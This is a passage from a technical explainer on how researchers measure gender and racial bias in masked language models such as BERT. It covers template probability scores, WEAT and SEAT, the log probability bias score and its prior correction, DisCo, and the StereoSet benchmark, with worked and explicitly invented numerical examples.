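# Measuring social bias in masked language models with templates and word lists

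## Masked language models and what a bias score measures

A masked language model is a neural network that predicts a missing word from the words on both sides of it. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known example, a Google model of the same name whose basic design RoBERTa, ALBERT and many others follow. For any gap in a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every entry in its vocabulary. To test for social bias, researchers write a short sentence with a gap, such as "[MASK] is a doctor", and compare the probability of "he" with that of "she". The result is easy to calculate but harder to interpret, because researchers use "bias" to mean at least four different things.

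Generative models, which write text from left to right, now do most general-purpose language work, but masked models remain common for sorting and searching text. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them when the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) lists text classification, sentiment analysis and name recognition as uses. In *Seq vs Seq* (2025), which pairs masked models with left-to-right ones, masked training worked better for classification and retrieval, and left-to-right training worked better for generation. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) still treats BERT and its relatives as the alternative to prompting GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5 in production. In 2026, Hugging Face's *BERT community* page showed 41.8 million downloads for a single version of BERT, though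 one program can download the same file many times.

### From a gap to a probability

BERT first cuts a text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. A common word is one token. A rarer word falls into subword tokens: "souvenir" becomes "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where the hash signs mark the continuation of a word. Each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers, and a stack of layers (12 in the smaller version of BERT) repeatedly updates every vector with information from all the other positions, left and right. At the position of [MASK], an output layer turns the final vector into one number $z_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary $V$. A function called softmax converts those numbers into probabilities that add up to one:

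$$P(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v \in V} e^{z_v}}$$

Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021) report in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* that BERT gives "He" a probability of 0.615 in "[MASK] is a doctor." The remaining 0.385 is spread across every other token in the vocabulary, including "She", so the probability of "He" alone does not determine the gap between the two pronouns' probabilities.

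These probabilities come from training on text. Devlin and colleagues trained their network on 800 million words of books and 2,500 million words of English Wikipedia. They chose 15% of the token positions at random and adjusted the network to give the original tokens at those positions higher probability. They put [MASK] at only 80% of the chosen positions, because it never occurs in the tasks people later use the model for. They put a random token at another 10% and left the original token at the last 10%. This procedure rewards the network for predicting the text, whether or not the text is fair or accurate about the world. If "he is a doctor" appears in the text more often than "she is a doctor", the network predicts the text better by giving "he" the higher probability.

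A generative model such as GPT-2 predicts each token only from the tokens before it. In "He is a doctor", the probability of "He" cannot depend on the profession, because the profession comes later. One can still compare the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and after "She is a", or score the whole sentence by its log probability. This is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

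Masked models offer no such sum, since every prediction uses both sides. Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, worked out a substitute for ranking the candidate outputs of speech recognisers and translation systems. They hide each token in turn, look up the log probability of the original, and add the results:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t=1}^{|W|} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

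Here $W_{\setminus t}$ is the sentence without token $t$. The sum is the pseudo-log-likelihood, or pseudo-likelihood for short. It ranks sentences well, but it is not the sentence's probability. In "She is a nurse", the term for "She" uses "nurse" and the term for "nurse" uses "She", so an association between the two words enters the sum twice, but it enters the left-to-right sum only once.

Subword tokens cause a further distortion. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, showed that the pseudo-likelihood is far too high for words that the vocabulary splits. In "souvenir", for example, "so" is easy to predict when "##uven" and "##ir" are visible. On a set of short sentences in which BERT splits about a fifth of the words, longer sentences even scored as more probable than shorter ones. Their remedy is to hide the later pieces of a word along with the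 piece being scored. In bias research, the problem is acute for first names. When Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, used a standard list of African American names, they found only five of them in BERT's vocabulary. Dropping the other names leaves a tiny sample, but keeping them and using the uncorrected score inflates their probability because the vocabulary splits them.

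### Templates and word lists

A template is a sentence frame with slots, such as "[GROUP WORD] is a [TRAIT WORD]". Group words mark a social group ("he", "she", a first name). Trait words are the professions, adjectives or activities whose association with the group is in question. A researcher can hide the group word and compare two groups, or fix the group word and look at what the model puts in the trait slot. Hugging Face's *BERT base model (cased)* page gives an example of fixing the group word, with the five most probable completions for each of two sentences:

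| "The man worked as a [MASK]." | Probability | "The woman worked as a [MASK]." | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| lawyer | 0.048 | nurse | 0.169 |
| waiter | 0.037 | waitress | 0.150 |
| cop | 0.036 | maid | 0.056 |
| detective | 0.031 | housekeeper | 0.048 |
| doctor | 0.027 | cook | 0.030 |

The five completions for the woman take up 45% of the total probability and the five for the man only 18%, so the model's predictions are more concentrated on a few jobs for the woman. Part of the difference between the two lists comes from ordinary English, however. "Waiter" and "waitress" name the same job, and a model that failed to match them to "man" and "woman" would be worse at English.

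### From reaction times to word vectors

Measuring bias through pairs of word lists comes from psychology. In 1998 Anthony Greenwald, Debbie McGhee and Jordan Schwartz published the Implicit Association Test (IAT). A participant sorts words by pressing one of two keys, and each key serves two categories, for instance "Black" and "pleasant" for one key and "White" and "unpleasant" for the other. The pairings then switch, and if the participant sorts faster under one pairing, psychologists take this as a sign of a stronger association between the categories that share a key. They still argue about how reliable and valid the test is.

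Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, carried the design over to word embeddings. An embedding gives each word one vector, and words that occur in similar company get vectors that point in similar directions. In place of response times their word embedding association test (WEAT) uses the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. Let $X$ and $Y$ be male and female names, and $A$ and $B$ career words and family words. For a single name $w$, the association is

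$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

and the effect size compares the two sets of names:

$$d = \frac{\bar{s}_X - \bar{s}_Y}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{s}_X$ is the average association of the male names, $\bar{s}_Y$ is the average for the female names, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the association over all the names.

The p-value comes from a permutation test, which pools the names, splits them in half in every possible way (12,870 ways for eight names of each gender) and counts how often a split produces a larger difference than the actual split by gender.

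Caliskan and colleagues obtained $d = 1.81$ for the association of names with career and family in GloVe, an embedding built from 840 billion tokens of web text. The human study that supplied the words had found 0.72. Caliskan and colleagues warn that the two effect sizes do not have the same interpretation. The denominator is the spread across words for the embedding but across people in the IAT, so the figures do not show that the embedding is more than twice as biased as people. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) also cites a proof by Ethayarajh and colleagues that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

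These papers use the words "target" and "attribute" in opposite ways. In the method section of Caliskan and colleagues, "programmer" and "nurse" are targets and "man" and "woman" are attributes, and *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) follows that usage. For Kurita and colleagues, "he" and "she" are the targets and "programmer" is an attribute, and *Are We Consistently Biased?* (2019) also uses "target" for the groups being compared. The numerator of $d$ is the same whichever pair of lists is labeled $X$ and $Y$, but the standard deviation in the denominator differs, and so does the permutation test, which shuffles names under one labeling and trait words under the other.

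### Why cosine similarity failed on BERT

WEAT assumes that each word has one vector, but BERT computes a new vector for a word in every sentence. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) therefore placed the WEAT words in sentences such as "This is Katie." and "Jamel is here." and compared the vectors of whole sentences. They called these frames "semantically bleached" because they are meant to add as little meaning as possible to the word. Their sentence encoder association test (SEAT) uses the formula above, with sentences in place of words.

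BERT showed much less measured bias than a sentence vector made by averaging GloVe embeddings on the test of male and female names with career and family, with an effect size of 0.08 against 1.74. Two other tests should agree closely, since one pairs gender with mathematics and art and the other with science and art. The averaged GloVe vectors gave a p-value of $10^{-5}$ on both, but BERT gave $10^{-5}$ on one and 0.14 on the other, and the first GPT model gave 0.89 and $10^{-4}$. May and colleagues concluded that SEAT can detect the presence of bias but not its absence. They suspected that their frames carried more meaning than intended, or that cosine similarity is a poor measure of likeness for such models.

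The choice of vector may have contributed. For BERT, May and colleagues used the vector of a marker that begins every input. Devlin and colleagues had noted that this vector does not meaningfully represent a sentence until the model is trained further on a task. Kurita and colleagues instead used the final-layer vectors of the words themselves, but they still found no significant association in any of five WEAT tests on BERT, not even between flowers and pleasantness.

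The way the models learn may explain this. In GloVe, the similarity of two vectors is related to how often the words occur near each other, so a cosine reflects the text fairly directly. BERT's training adjusts output probabilities and puts no comparable condition on the angle between two vectors. Kurita and colleagues used the output probabilities instead. Their log probability bias score compares the probabilities of two group words in a template, after correcting for how probable each word is when the trait word is also hidden. It produced significant associations in all five tests, with effect sizes between 0.85 and 1.13.

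That comparison is weaker evidence for probabilities over cosines than it seems, because Kurita and colleagues changed the words as well as the measure. The cosine test used the original lists, minus any words missing from BERT's vocabulary, while the probability test used a handful of common words such as "he", "she", "boys" and "girls" in grammatical sentences. In the test of European American and African American names, the cosine version had the larger effect size (1.00 against 0.89) but was not statistically significant. Later work still supports the change of method. Delobelle and colleagues found that embedding-based scores depend heavily on which vector one extracts, and they advise against such measures.

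### Four things called bias

In the broadest usage, bias is a statistical association in which a model connects a word more strongly with one group than with another. Caliskan and colleagues count the link between flowers and pleasantness as a bias in this sense, although it is morally neutral. The nurse example also qualifies. "Nurse" has a probability of 0.169 after "The woman worked as a" but is not in the top five after "The man worked as a", where the fifth entry has 0.027. The model therefore rates "nurse" at least six times as likely for the woman as for the man in this one template.

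Others use "bias" to mean a departure from real-world proportions, and whether a model is biased in this sense can depend on which word is masked. Far fewer than one employed woman in six is a nurse, so 0.169 is much too high as an estimate of the share of employed women who are nurses. For "[MASK] is a nurse", however, the natural comparison is the share of nurses who are women. If nine nurses in ten are women and the model divides its probability between "she" and "he" in that ratio, there is no departure. For GloVe, Caliskan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.90 between the female association of 50 occupation words and the percentage of women in those occupations. This shows that the embedding tracks the labour market, but it could still exaggerate the differences between occupations, because multiplying every association by the same factor would leave the correlation unchanged. It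 is also unclear why the labour market should be the standard for a model that learned from novels and encyclopedia articles, which do not mention jobs in proportion to how many people hold them.

A stereotype is a shared belief about what members of a group are like or ought to do. BERT's probabilities can't show whether "nurses are women" is a stereotype, so researchers have to establish that from other sources. May and colleagues, for example, took adjectives for a test of the "angry black woman" stereotype from sociological writing. A model can also match real proportions and still stereotype. If a program fills in "she" for every nurse whose gender the text leaves open, it will usually be right, but it will be applying a generalisation about a group to each individual, which is what people object to in stereotyping. Completing "The woman worked as a" with "waitress" raises no such objection,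 although the association is almost as strong as for "nurse", because "waitress" already means a woman.

Finally, bias can mean unequal treatment in use. Researchers test for it with BiasInBios, a collection of English biographies, by having a model predict each person's profession and comparing how often it is right for women and men in the same profession. If a classifier recognises 90 of 100 female nurses and 75 of 100 male nurses, the 15-point difference is unequal treatment that disadvantages the men. The template score for "nurse" and "she" could not show whether this difference exists, how large it is or whether it matters to the people concerned.

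Intrinsic measures, such as WEAT, SEAT and every template-based score, test the pretrained model itself. Extrinsic measures, such as BiasInBios, test the model on a task, usually after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of that task. According to Hugging Face, the bias in its man-and-woman example "will also affect all fine-tuned versions of this model", but Delobelle and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether intrinsic bias carries over in this way. Fine-tuning data can also introduce bias, so bias found by an extrinsic measure may come from the pretrained model, the labelled examples, or both.

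## Scores from the probabilities of words in a template

The simplest template score is one probability divided by another. The researcher puts a trait word into "[MASK] is a [TRAIT WORD]", looks up the probabilities of "he" and "she" at the mask, and divides the first by the second. For "programmer", this pronoun ratio is

$$R = \frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{[MASK] is a programmer})}{P(\text{she} \mid \text{[MASK] is a programmer})}$$

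A ratio of 1 means that the two pronouns are equally probable. Researchers often use the logarithm of the ratio, because a tenfold lead for "he" and a tenfold lead for "she" are then equally far from zero. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, which cancels and leaves $R = e^{z_{\text{he}} - z_{\text{she}}}$, so the ratio depends only on the logits of the two pronouns and not on the rest of the vocabulary. Probabilities of 0.60 and 0.06 give a ratio of 10, and so do 0.0006 and 0.00006, although in the second case the model would almost never fill in either pronoun.

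### Correcting for the prior

A high ratio for "programmer" may have little to do with programming. If "he" is far more common than "she" in the training text, it will tend to lead in any sentence of this shape. The log probability bias score (LPBS) of Kurita and colleagues is meant to remove that general lead. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write a template and fill in the trait word: "[GROUP WORD] is a programmer".
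2. Mask the group word and look up the probability of "he" at the mask.
3. Mask the trait word too, which leaves "[MASK] is a [MASK]", and look up the probability of "he" at the first mask. This is the prior.
4. Divide the probability from step 2 by the prior and take the logarithm.

The result is positive if the trait word makes "he" more probable than it was without the trait word. The researcher does the same for "she" and subtracts:

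$$\mathrm{LPBS} = \log\frac{P(\text{he})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})} - \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})}$$

The following numbers are invented:

| | "he" | "she" | "he" divided by "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in "[MASK] is a programmer" | 0.60 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Prior in "[MASK] is a [MASK]" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 |
| Probability divided by prior | 1.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The raw ratio is 10, the corrected ratio is 2.5, and the LPBS is the natural logarithm of 2.5, about 0.92. If the prior of "she" were 0.05 and everything else stayed the same, the raw ratio would still be 10, but 0.06 divided by 0.05 is 1.2, so the corrected ratio would fall to 1.25 and the LPBS to 0.22. The word "programmer" would then make "she" slightly more probable instead of less. A change of five percentage points in a sentence that mentions no profession would remove three quarters of the score,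 so the score is very sensitive to noise in a small prior.

### What Kurita and colleagues found

Kurita and colleagues applied the LPBS to five pairs of trait-word lists from the WEAT. For the three gender tests they put "he", "she", "boys", "girls", "men" and "women" into frames such as "[GROUP WORD] likes [TRAIT WORD]" and averaged the scores for each trait word. They then compared the average for one list, such as career words, with the average for the other, such as family words. Puttick, Rankwiler and colleagues (2024), in *The BIAS Detection Framework*, write the effect size as

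$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\mathrm{LPBS}(a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\mathrm{LPBS}(b)}{\sigma}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the two lists of trait words and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the score over all of them. The permutation test reshuffles the trait words between the two lists, whereas the WEAT reshuffles the names. Reshuffling the group words was hardly possible here, since the test on race had only two of them, "black" and "white".

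| Test | Effect size with cosines | Effect size with LPBS |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasant and unpleasant | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| European American and African American, pleasant and unpleasant | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Male and female, career and family | 0.50 | 1.13 |
| Male and female, mathematics and arts | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Male and female, science and arts | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Only the LPBS results were significant, all five at the 0.01 level.

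The raw log ratio would have given the same five results, so the experiment is no evidence for or against dividing by the prior. The prior comes from the template with the trait word masked, so it is the same for "executive" as for "parents". Dividing by it subtracts the same number from every trait word's log ratio, which does not change the difference between the two averages, the standard deviation or the result of the permutation test.

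The correction does matter when the sign of each score counts, as it did in a second experiment. Kurita and colleagues took the 1,000 best-paid records from a list of public employees in Montgomery County, Maryland, as a stand-in for prestigious jobs. They also used 234 positive adjectives, 292 negative adjectives, and technology skills from the American occupational database O*NET. Jobs and adjectives went into "[GROUP WORD] is [TRAIT WORD]" and skills into "[GROUP WORD] can do [TRAIT WORD]". They then counted how many trait words BERT associated more strongly with "he" than with "she":

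| Trait words | Share associated more strongly with "he" |
|---|---|
| Job titles | 88.5% |
| Positive adjectives | 80.0% |
| Negative adjectives | 78.9% |
| Skills | 84.0% |

Kurita and colleagues take these figures as proof that BERT strongly prefers male pronouns, and they warn against using it to filter résumés. The two rows of adjectives suggest a more limited reading. Positive and negative adjectives gave almost the same share, so the adjective's meaning hardly mattered, and filling in nearly any word raised "he" relative to "she". Part of the general lead of "he" seems to have remained after the correction. The share for job titles is only about nine percentage points higher than for adjectives, which is much less striking than 88.5%.

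Another weakness of the list of jobs is that a title many employees hold can appear in it many times. *FairDistillation* (Delobelle and Berendt, 2022) reused the list but removed the duplicates to stop common jobs from dominating. It still found an average LPBS of 1.16 for English BERT, in the stereotypical direction.

### The argument for dividing by the prior

Everyone in this debate accepts that the probability of "he" depends on more than the trait word, and the case for the correction starts from that point. Puttick and colleagues give the example of a training corpus with many more references to men than to women, which makes "he" more probable whatever the sentence is about.

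The next premise is that the general lead contains no information about the trait. If "he" is four times as probable as "she" in "[MASK] is a [MASK]", then a fourfold lead in "[MASK] is a programmer" shows nothing specific to programmers. This is sound as long as the question is about programmers, but the general lead may still be harmful.

The argument also assumes that the sentence with two masks measures only the general lead. Kurita and colleagues describe the prior as the probability of the word given the sentence structure and no other evidence. But "is a" is already evidence, because it makes some kinds of noun more likely than others in the second gap. If the model associates most of the nouns that fit with men, dividing by the prior removes some of the association that the score is supposed to measure. The high shares for adjectives suggest the opposite error, in which the prior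 understates how far "he" leads once a real word fills the gap.

Finally, the general lead and the effect of the trait word have to combine by multiplication, or division will not separate them. Bayes' rule gives a reason to think that they do. If all the probabilities came from one consistent joint distribution over both gaps, then

$$\frac{P(\text{he} \mid \text{programmer})}{P(\text{he})} = \frac{P(\text{programmer} \mid \text{he})}{P(\text{programmer})}$$

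The same holds for "she", and dividing the first equation by the second cancels $P(\text{programmer})$. The corrected ratio therefore equals $P(\text{programmer} \mid \text{he})$ divided by $P(\text{programmer} \mid \text{she})$. In the invented example, "programmer" would be 2.5 times as probable after "He is a" as after "She is a". BERT's training does not guarantee such consistency, because the model makes each prediction separately. A researcher can check it by masking the profession instead of the pronoun and comparing the two results.

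If all four premises hold, the trait word accounts for any remaining gap, but that gap is not necessarily a fault. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) computed the LPBS for SciBERT, a BERT model for scientific text, and for a version they trained further on hospital notes. They used templates in doctors' shorthand, such as "this is a 45 yo [GEND] with a pmh of diabetes", where "pmh" means past medical history. SciBERT showed a significant gender gap in two of eight medical topics. The hospital version showed a significant gap in seven, all with higher scores for the male words. Zhang and colleagues warn that a significant score need not mean unintended bias, because many diseases are more common in one sex.

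Men made up 55.8% of the patients with high blood pressure and about 56% of all patients in the prediction tasks that Zhang and colleagues built from the same hospital data. The condition was therefore about equally common in men and women, so a model that reproduced the records would have an LPBS near zero. The hospital model's score was 0.84, a corrected ratio of about 2.3. Women made up 51.6% of the patients with mental illness, but the score still leaned towards men, by 0.35. Differences between men and women in how common these conditions were cannot explain either result.

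### The prior as the bias itself

Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.80 and "she" 0.10 in every sentence. Its LPBS is zero for every profession, even though it fills in "he" far more often than "she". Critics of the correction are concerned about models like this.

Delobelle, Winters and Berendt (2020), in *RobBERT*, tested for gender bias in a Dutch model of the same name, which has the design of RoBERTa and was trained on 39 gigabytes of web text. They translated a list of English professions that crowd workers had rated as more male or more female, and put them into three templates. They then compared the ranks of "hij" (he) and "zij" (she) in the model's list of predictions, instead of dividing their probabilities. When the pronoun and the profession referred to the same person, the difference in rank followed the perceived gender of the profession. But "hij" ranked above "zij"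 for every profession except "actrice" (actress).

The template "[MASK] goes to a [PROFESSION]" served as a control. The pronoun and the profession refer to different people, so the profession should make no difference, and it made none. However, "hij" ("he") still ranked above "zij" ("she") every time. The researchers suspect that the training text covers men more. Part of the gap may also arise because Dutch has a second, unstressed word for "she", "ze", which takes some of the probability that would otherwise go to "zij".

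As the survey by Delobelle and colleagues points out, this team regarded the male prior as evidence of bias and the association with professions as normal, which is the opposite of the thinking behind the LPBS. Their reason is that Dutch has separate female forms for many professions, so a good model has to connect "actrice" with "zij", just as an English one has to connect "waitress" with "woman". Delobelle and Berendt conclude that the correlation is not necessarily undesirable but that the prior is, for example when a model assumes that all physicians are men. Research on German supports the point about grammar. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) reports that Marion Bartl and colleagues found German job titles with the female ending "-in" to be associated with female words in every profession, including those with about as many men as women. However, grammar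 cannot account for job titles without a gendered ending. If "zij" is a stronger prediction for some of those titles than for others, this is the same association that the LPBS measures in English.

Delobelle and Berendt then tried to remove the prior. In each of RobBERT's predictions, they replaced the probabilities of "hij" and "zij" with the average of the two, then trained a smaller model to imitate the modified predictions.

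| Model | Average lead of "hij" in ranks | LPBS |
|---|---|---|
| RobBERT | 7.47 | 1.13 |
| Smaller model, plain imitation | 6.66 | −0.45 |
| Smaller model, pronouns averaged | 3.98 | 1.14 |

The lead of "hij" almost halved, but the LPBS barely changed, from 1.13 to 1.14. The number of professions with the female pronoun ahead rose from 1 to 15. Delobelle and Berendt infer that their method corrects the prior while still letting the context affect individual predictions. Plain imitation alone moved the LPBS from 1.13 to −0.45 (middle row of the table), which weakens that interpretation. *RobBERTje* (2022), which introduced the smaller Dutch models, likewise reports that all but one of them overcorrected the stereotypes. In English, the LPBS fell from 1.16 to −0.27 with plain imitation and to −0.16 with averaged pronouns. Since the score changes this much for reasons unrelated to the pronoun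 rule, the match between 1.13 and 1.14 may be a coincidence. The experiment does show that the male lead can shrink substantially with almost no change in the LPBS.

Newer evidence from Dutch suggests that a male default can persist even when the sentence makes the person's gender clear. Klein and colleagues trained a Dutch BERT from scratch and examined the vectors of professions in sentences such as "Zij is een loodgieter" ("She is a plumber"). They found a direction in the vector space that separates male words from female ones, then checked which side each profession fell on. Job titles without a gendered ending fell on the male side even after "zij". The study measures vectors, not pronoun probabilities, so it does not show how large the prior is in this model. But because no pronoun was masked, the default is harder to explain as a side effect of word frequency in the masked position.

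The two camps need not choose, because the raw score is exactly the sum of the two quantities they disagree about:

$$\log R = \log\frac{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{he})}{P_{\text{prior}}(\text{she})} + \mathrm{LPBS}$$

In the invented example, the log of the raw ratio is $\ln 10 = \ln 4 + \ln 2.5$, where $\ln 4$ comes from the fourfold lead and $\ln 2.5$ is the LPBS. The LPBS shows whether the model connects programming with men more than it connects other jobs with men. The raw ratio is more useful to someone who will use the model to fill in pronouns, because it describes the output that readers will see. A paper that reports only the LPBS leaves out the fourfold lead, so it is better to report both parts.

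### DisCo: letting the model choose the words

The LPBS can only test trait words that a researcher has thought of. *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models* (Webster, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced DisCo, short for "discovery of correlations", which takes the words from the model's predictions instead. The researcher puts a group word in one slot of a template and masks the other, as in "Maria studied [MASK] at college", and repeats this for a long list of female and male group words. For each sentence, DisCo keeps the three most probable fills.

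A chi-squared test then compares how often each fill appears for each gender with how often it would be expected to appear if gender made no difference. Because DisCo runs many tests, some would be significant by chance, so Webster and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. The score is the number of fills that differ significantly between the genders, averaged over the templates. A score of 3 means that an average of three words per template appear significantly more often for one gender than for the other.

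In an invented example, DisCo puts 100 female and 100 male names into "[NAME] likes to [MASK]" and runs 200 tests in total, so the p-value threshold is 0.00025. If "cook" is among the top three fills for 60 of the female names and 20 of the male names, chi-squared is 33.3 and the p-value is about $10^{-8}$, so "cook" adds one to the count. If "read" is among the top three for 45 female names and 35 male names, chi-squared is only 2.1, which is too small to meet the threshold, so "read" is not counted.

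DisCo thus counts the words that differ between the genders but ignores the size of each difference. "Cook" would still add only one if it appeared for all the women and none of the men. Scores from lists of different lengths are also hard to compare, because a longer list lets smaller differences count. With 2,000 names of each gender and the same percentages, chi-squared for "read" would be 41.7, and "read" would count too.

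Webster and colleagues used two lists. One contains first names from United States Social Security records, each with more than 80% of its bearers in one gender. The other contains gendered nouns, as in "the poetess likes to [MASK]". These are the scores for the models as their makers released them:

| Model | DisCo with names | DisCo with gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT Base | 3.7 | 0.4 |
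| ALBERT Large | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| BERT Small | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT Medium | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| BERT Base | 3.7 | 0.8 |
| BERT Large | 3.4 | 1.0 |

To see what scores chance alone would produce, they assigned the names and nouns to random groups instead of gender groups and ran the measure again. The result was always 0.0 or 0.1. They take this as evidence that any score above zero reflects gender. This is convincing for the names, but a score of 0.2 with nouns is not far above the highest value that chance produced. The check also cannot show which property of the names is responsible, because female and male names can also differ in typical age or ethnic background, and random groups mix all of these together.

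The two lists rank the models differently. BERT Large has the highest score of the six with nouns but only the fourth highest with names. ALBERT Large has no significant fills with nouns, so a researcher who used only that list might call it free of gendered associations, but it averages more than three per template with names. Scores can also differ between two halves of the same list. On a version of BERT Large that distinguishes capital letters, names from A to M gave a score of 3.9 and names from N to Z gave 2.5.

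DisCo also tests different subject matter from the LPBS. Five of its fourteen templates concern courses or school subjects, and four are variations on "likes to". None is about a profession, as "[MASK] is a programmer" is. Webster and colleagues report that art and music were consistently gendered subjects of study, while "play", "cook" and "read" were gendered activities. Both measures, however, exclude the prior. DisCo supplies the group word itself, so the overall frequency of "he" or of male names never enters the score, and DisCo would not detect the male lead in RobBERT.

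The choice of three fills is arbitrary. Webster and colleagues kept the number small because the shape of the probability distribution differs so much between models. In 2021 Anne Lauscher and colleagues instead kept every fill with a probability above 0.1, according to the survey by Delobelle and colleagues. This threshold excludes words that rank third with a tiny probability, but it also makes the result depend on how concentrated the predictions are. In the Hugging Face example, the most probable completion of "The man worked as a [MASK]" has a probability of only 0.048. The threshold would therefore keep no words for the man and two for the woman, "nurse" and "waitress", while the top-three rule would keep three for each.

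Delobelle and Berendt changed both the cut-off in DisCo and the quantity it measures. The original version gave them no significant fills, so they measured differences in the probabilities of the predicted words instead. Their score can be negative and is −0.48 for BERT, whereas Webster and colleagues report values between 0 and about 4. "DisCo scores" from different papers can therefore be on unrelated scales.

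### The scores in recent software and studies

Both ways of using probabilities remain in circulation. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025), in *FairLangProc*, present a Python package that computes the LPBS for any masked model in the Hugging Face format. The user supplies sentences, pairs of group words and a list of trait words. The package also includes an extension to more than two groups, the categorical bias score of Jaimeen Ahn and Alice Oh, which takes the variance of the corrected log probabilities over all the group words:

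$$\mathrm{CBS} = \operatorname{Var}_{g}\left(\log\frac{P(g)}{P_{\text{prior}}(g)}\right)$$

For a set of religions or nationalities, this gives one number, whereas the LPBS requires a separate score for each pair. However, the variance does not show which groups the model favours. With two groups, it equals a quarter of the squared LPBS, or about 0.21 in the programmer example, and it would be the same if the model favoured "she" for "programmer" by the same factor.

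The framework by Puttick and colleagues is part of an EU-funded project on bias in recruitment software. It covers several European languages, where a template that is grammatical for one noun is often ungrammatical for the next. They first solved this by using only the two words side by side, without a sentence, in effect "[MASK] programmer". They argue that the scores can still corroborate other measurements or catch biases that other methods miss. But a bare pair of words is very unlike the text these models learned from, so both the probability and the prior come from an unnatural input.

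Other researchers have gone back to the uncorrected ratio. Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models*, average the base-2 logarithm of the pronoun ratio over 51 templates for each occupation. They then drop the sign and average over 60 occupations:

$$\mathrm{MALoR} = \frac{1}{60}\sum_{j=1}^{60}\left|\frac{1}{51}\sum_{i=1}^{51}\log_2\frac{P(\text{he})_{ij}}{P(\text{she})_{ij}}\right|$$

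The name stands for "mean absolute log of ratio". A value of 1 corresponds to a typical lead of a factor of two for one pronoun or the other. They computed it for "he" and "she" in sentences such as "[MASK] dreams of being a full-time engineer", and for "his" and "her" in sentences such as "[MASK] dream is to become a full-time engineer":

| Model | "he" and "she" | "his" and "her" |
|---|---|---|
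| BERT Base | 1.27 | 2.51 |
| BERT Large | 1.98 | 2.55 |
| DistilBERT | 0.63 | 2.09 |
| RoBERTa Base | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| RoBERTa Large | 0.79 | 1.81 |
| ALBERT Base | 0.62 | 2.58 |
| ALBERT Large | 0.25 | 2.26 |

Hossain and colleagues consider their measure more reliable than the LPBS and DisCo because it averages over many templates and occupations. Averaging reduces the influence of any one sentence, but the scores in the table still depend heavily on the pair of pronouns. Switching from "he" and "she" to "his" and "her" moves RoBERTa Base from the second-highest score to the lowest, and ALBERT Base from the second-lowest to the highest.

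Without a prior, one cannot tell whether these differences come from the occupations. A model in which "he" is twice as probable as "she" for all 60 occupations has a MALoR of 1. So does a model in which "he" is twice as probable for 30 occupations and "she" is twice as probable for the other 30. The first model favors "he" equally for every occupation, while the second divides the occupations by gender and favors neither pronoun overall.

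## Sentence-pair benchmarks and the need for control groups

Template scores depend on sentences that hardly anyone would write and on trait words that a researcher picked. In 2020 two teams paid crowd workers to write more natural sentences about stereotypes. The resulting datasets, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, contain pairs in which one version is more stereotypical than the other. The main result is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotypical version the higher score. Both teams regard 50% as the score of an unbiased model.

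### StereoSet: two words for one gap

For *StereoSet*, Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020) gave each crowdworker a term for a group, such as "girl", and asked for a stereotypical word, an anti-stereotypical word and an unrelated one. The worker then wrote a sentence with a gap that the first two words would fit and the third would not. One item was "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with the options "soft", "determined" and "fish". Five other workers labelled the options, and the team kept the 83% of items on which at least three agreed. The dataset has 16,995 items on gender, profession, race and religion. Half of them have whole follow-up sentences as options, and studies of masked models usually leave these items out.

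Let $M$ be the words that differ between two versions of a sentence $S$, and $U$ the words they share. StereoSet hides the differing words and scores them from the shared ones:

$$\mathrm{SSS}(S) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{w \in M}\log P(w \mid U)$$

The average matters only if the vocabulary splits the word into several tokens. In an invented example, a model gives "weak" a probability of 0.006 in "Women are [MASK]" and "strong" a probability of 0.003. The log-probability scores are −5.12 for "weak" and −5.81 for "strong", a difference of 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The pair counts as one stereotypical preference, as it would if the probability of "weak" were only one per cent higher than that of "strong".

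The unrelated word measures whether the model knows English. The language modelling score (lms) is the percentage of comparisons in which a meaningful option beats the unrelated one. Nadeem and colleagues combine it with the stereotype score (ss) in a single number:

$$\mathrm{icat} = \mathrm{lms} \times \frac{\min(\mathrm{ss},\, 100 - \mathrm{ss})}{50}$$

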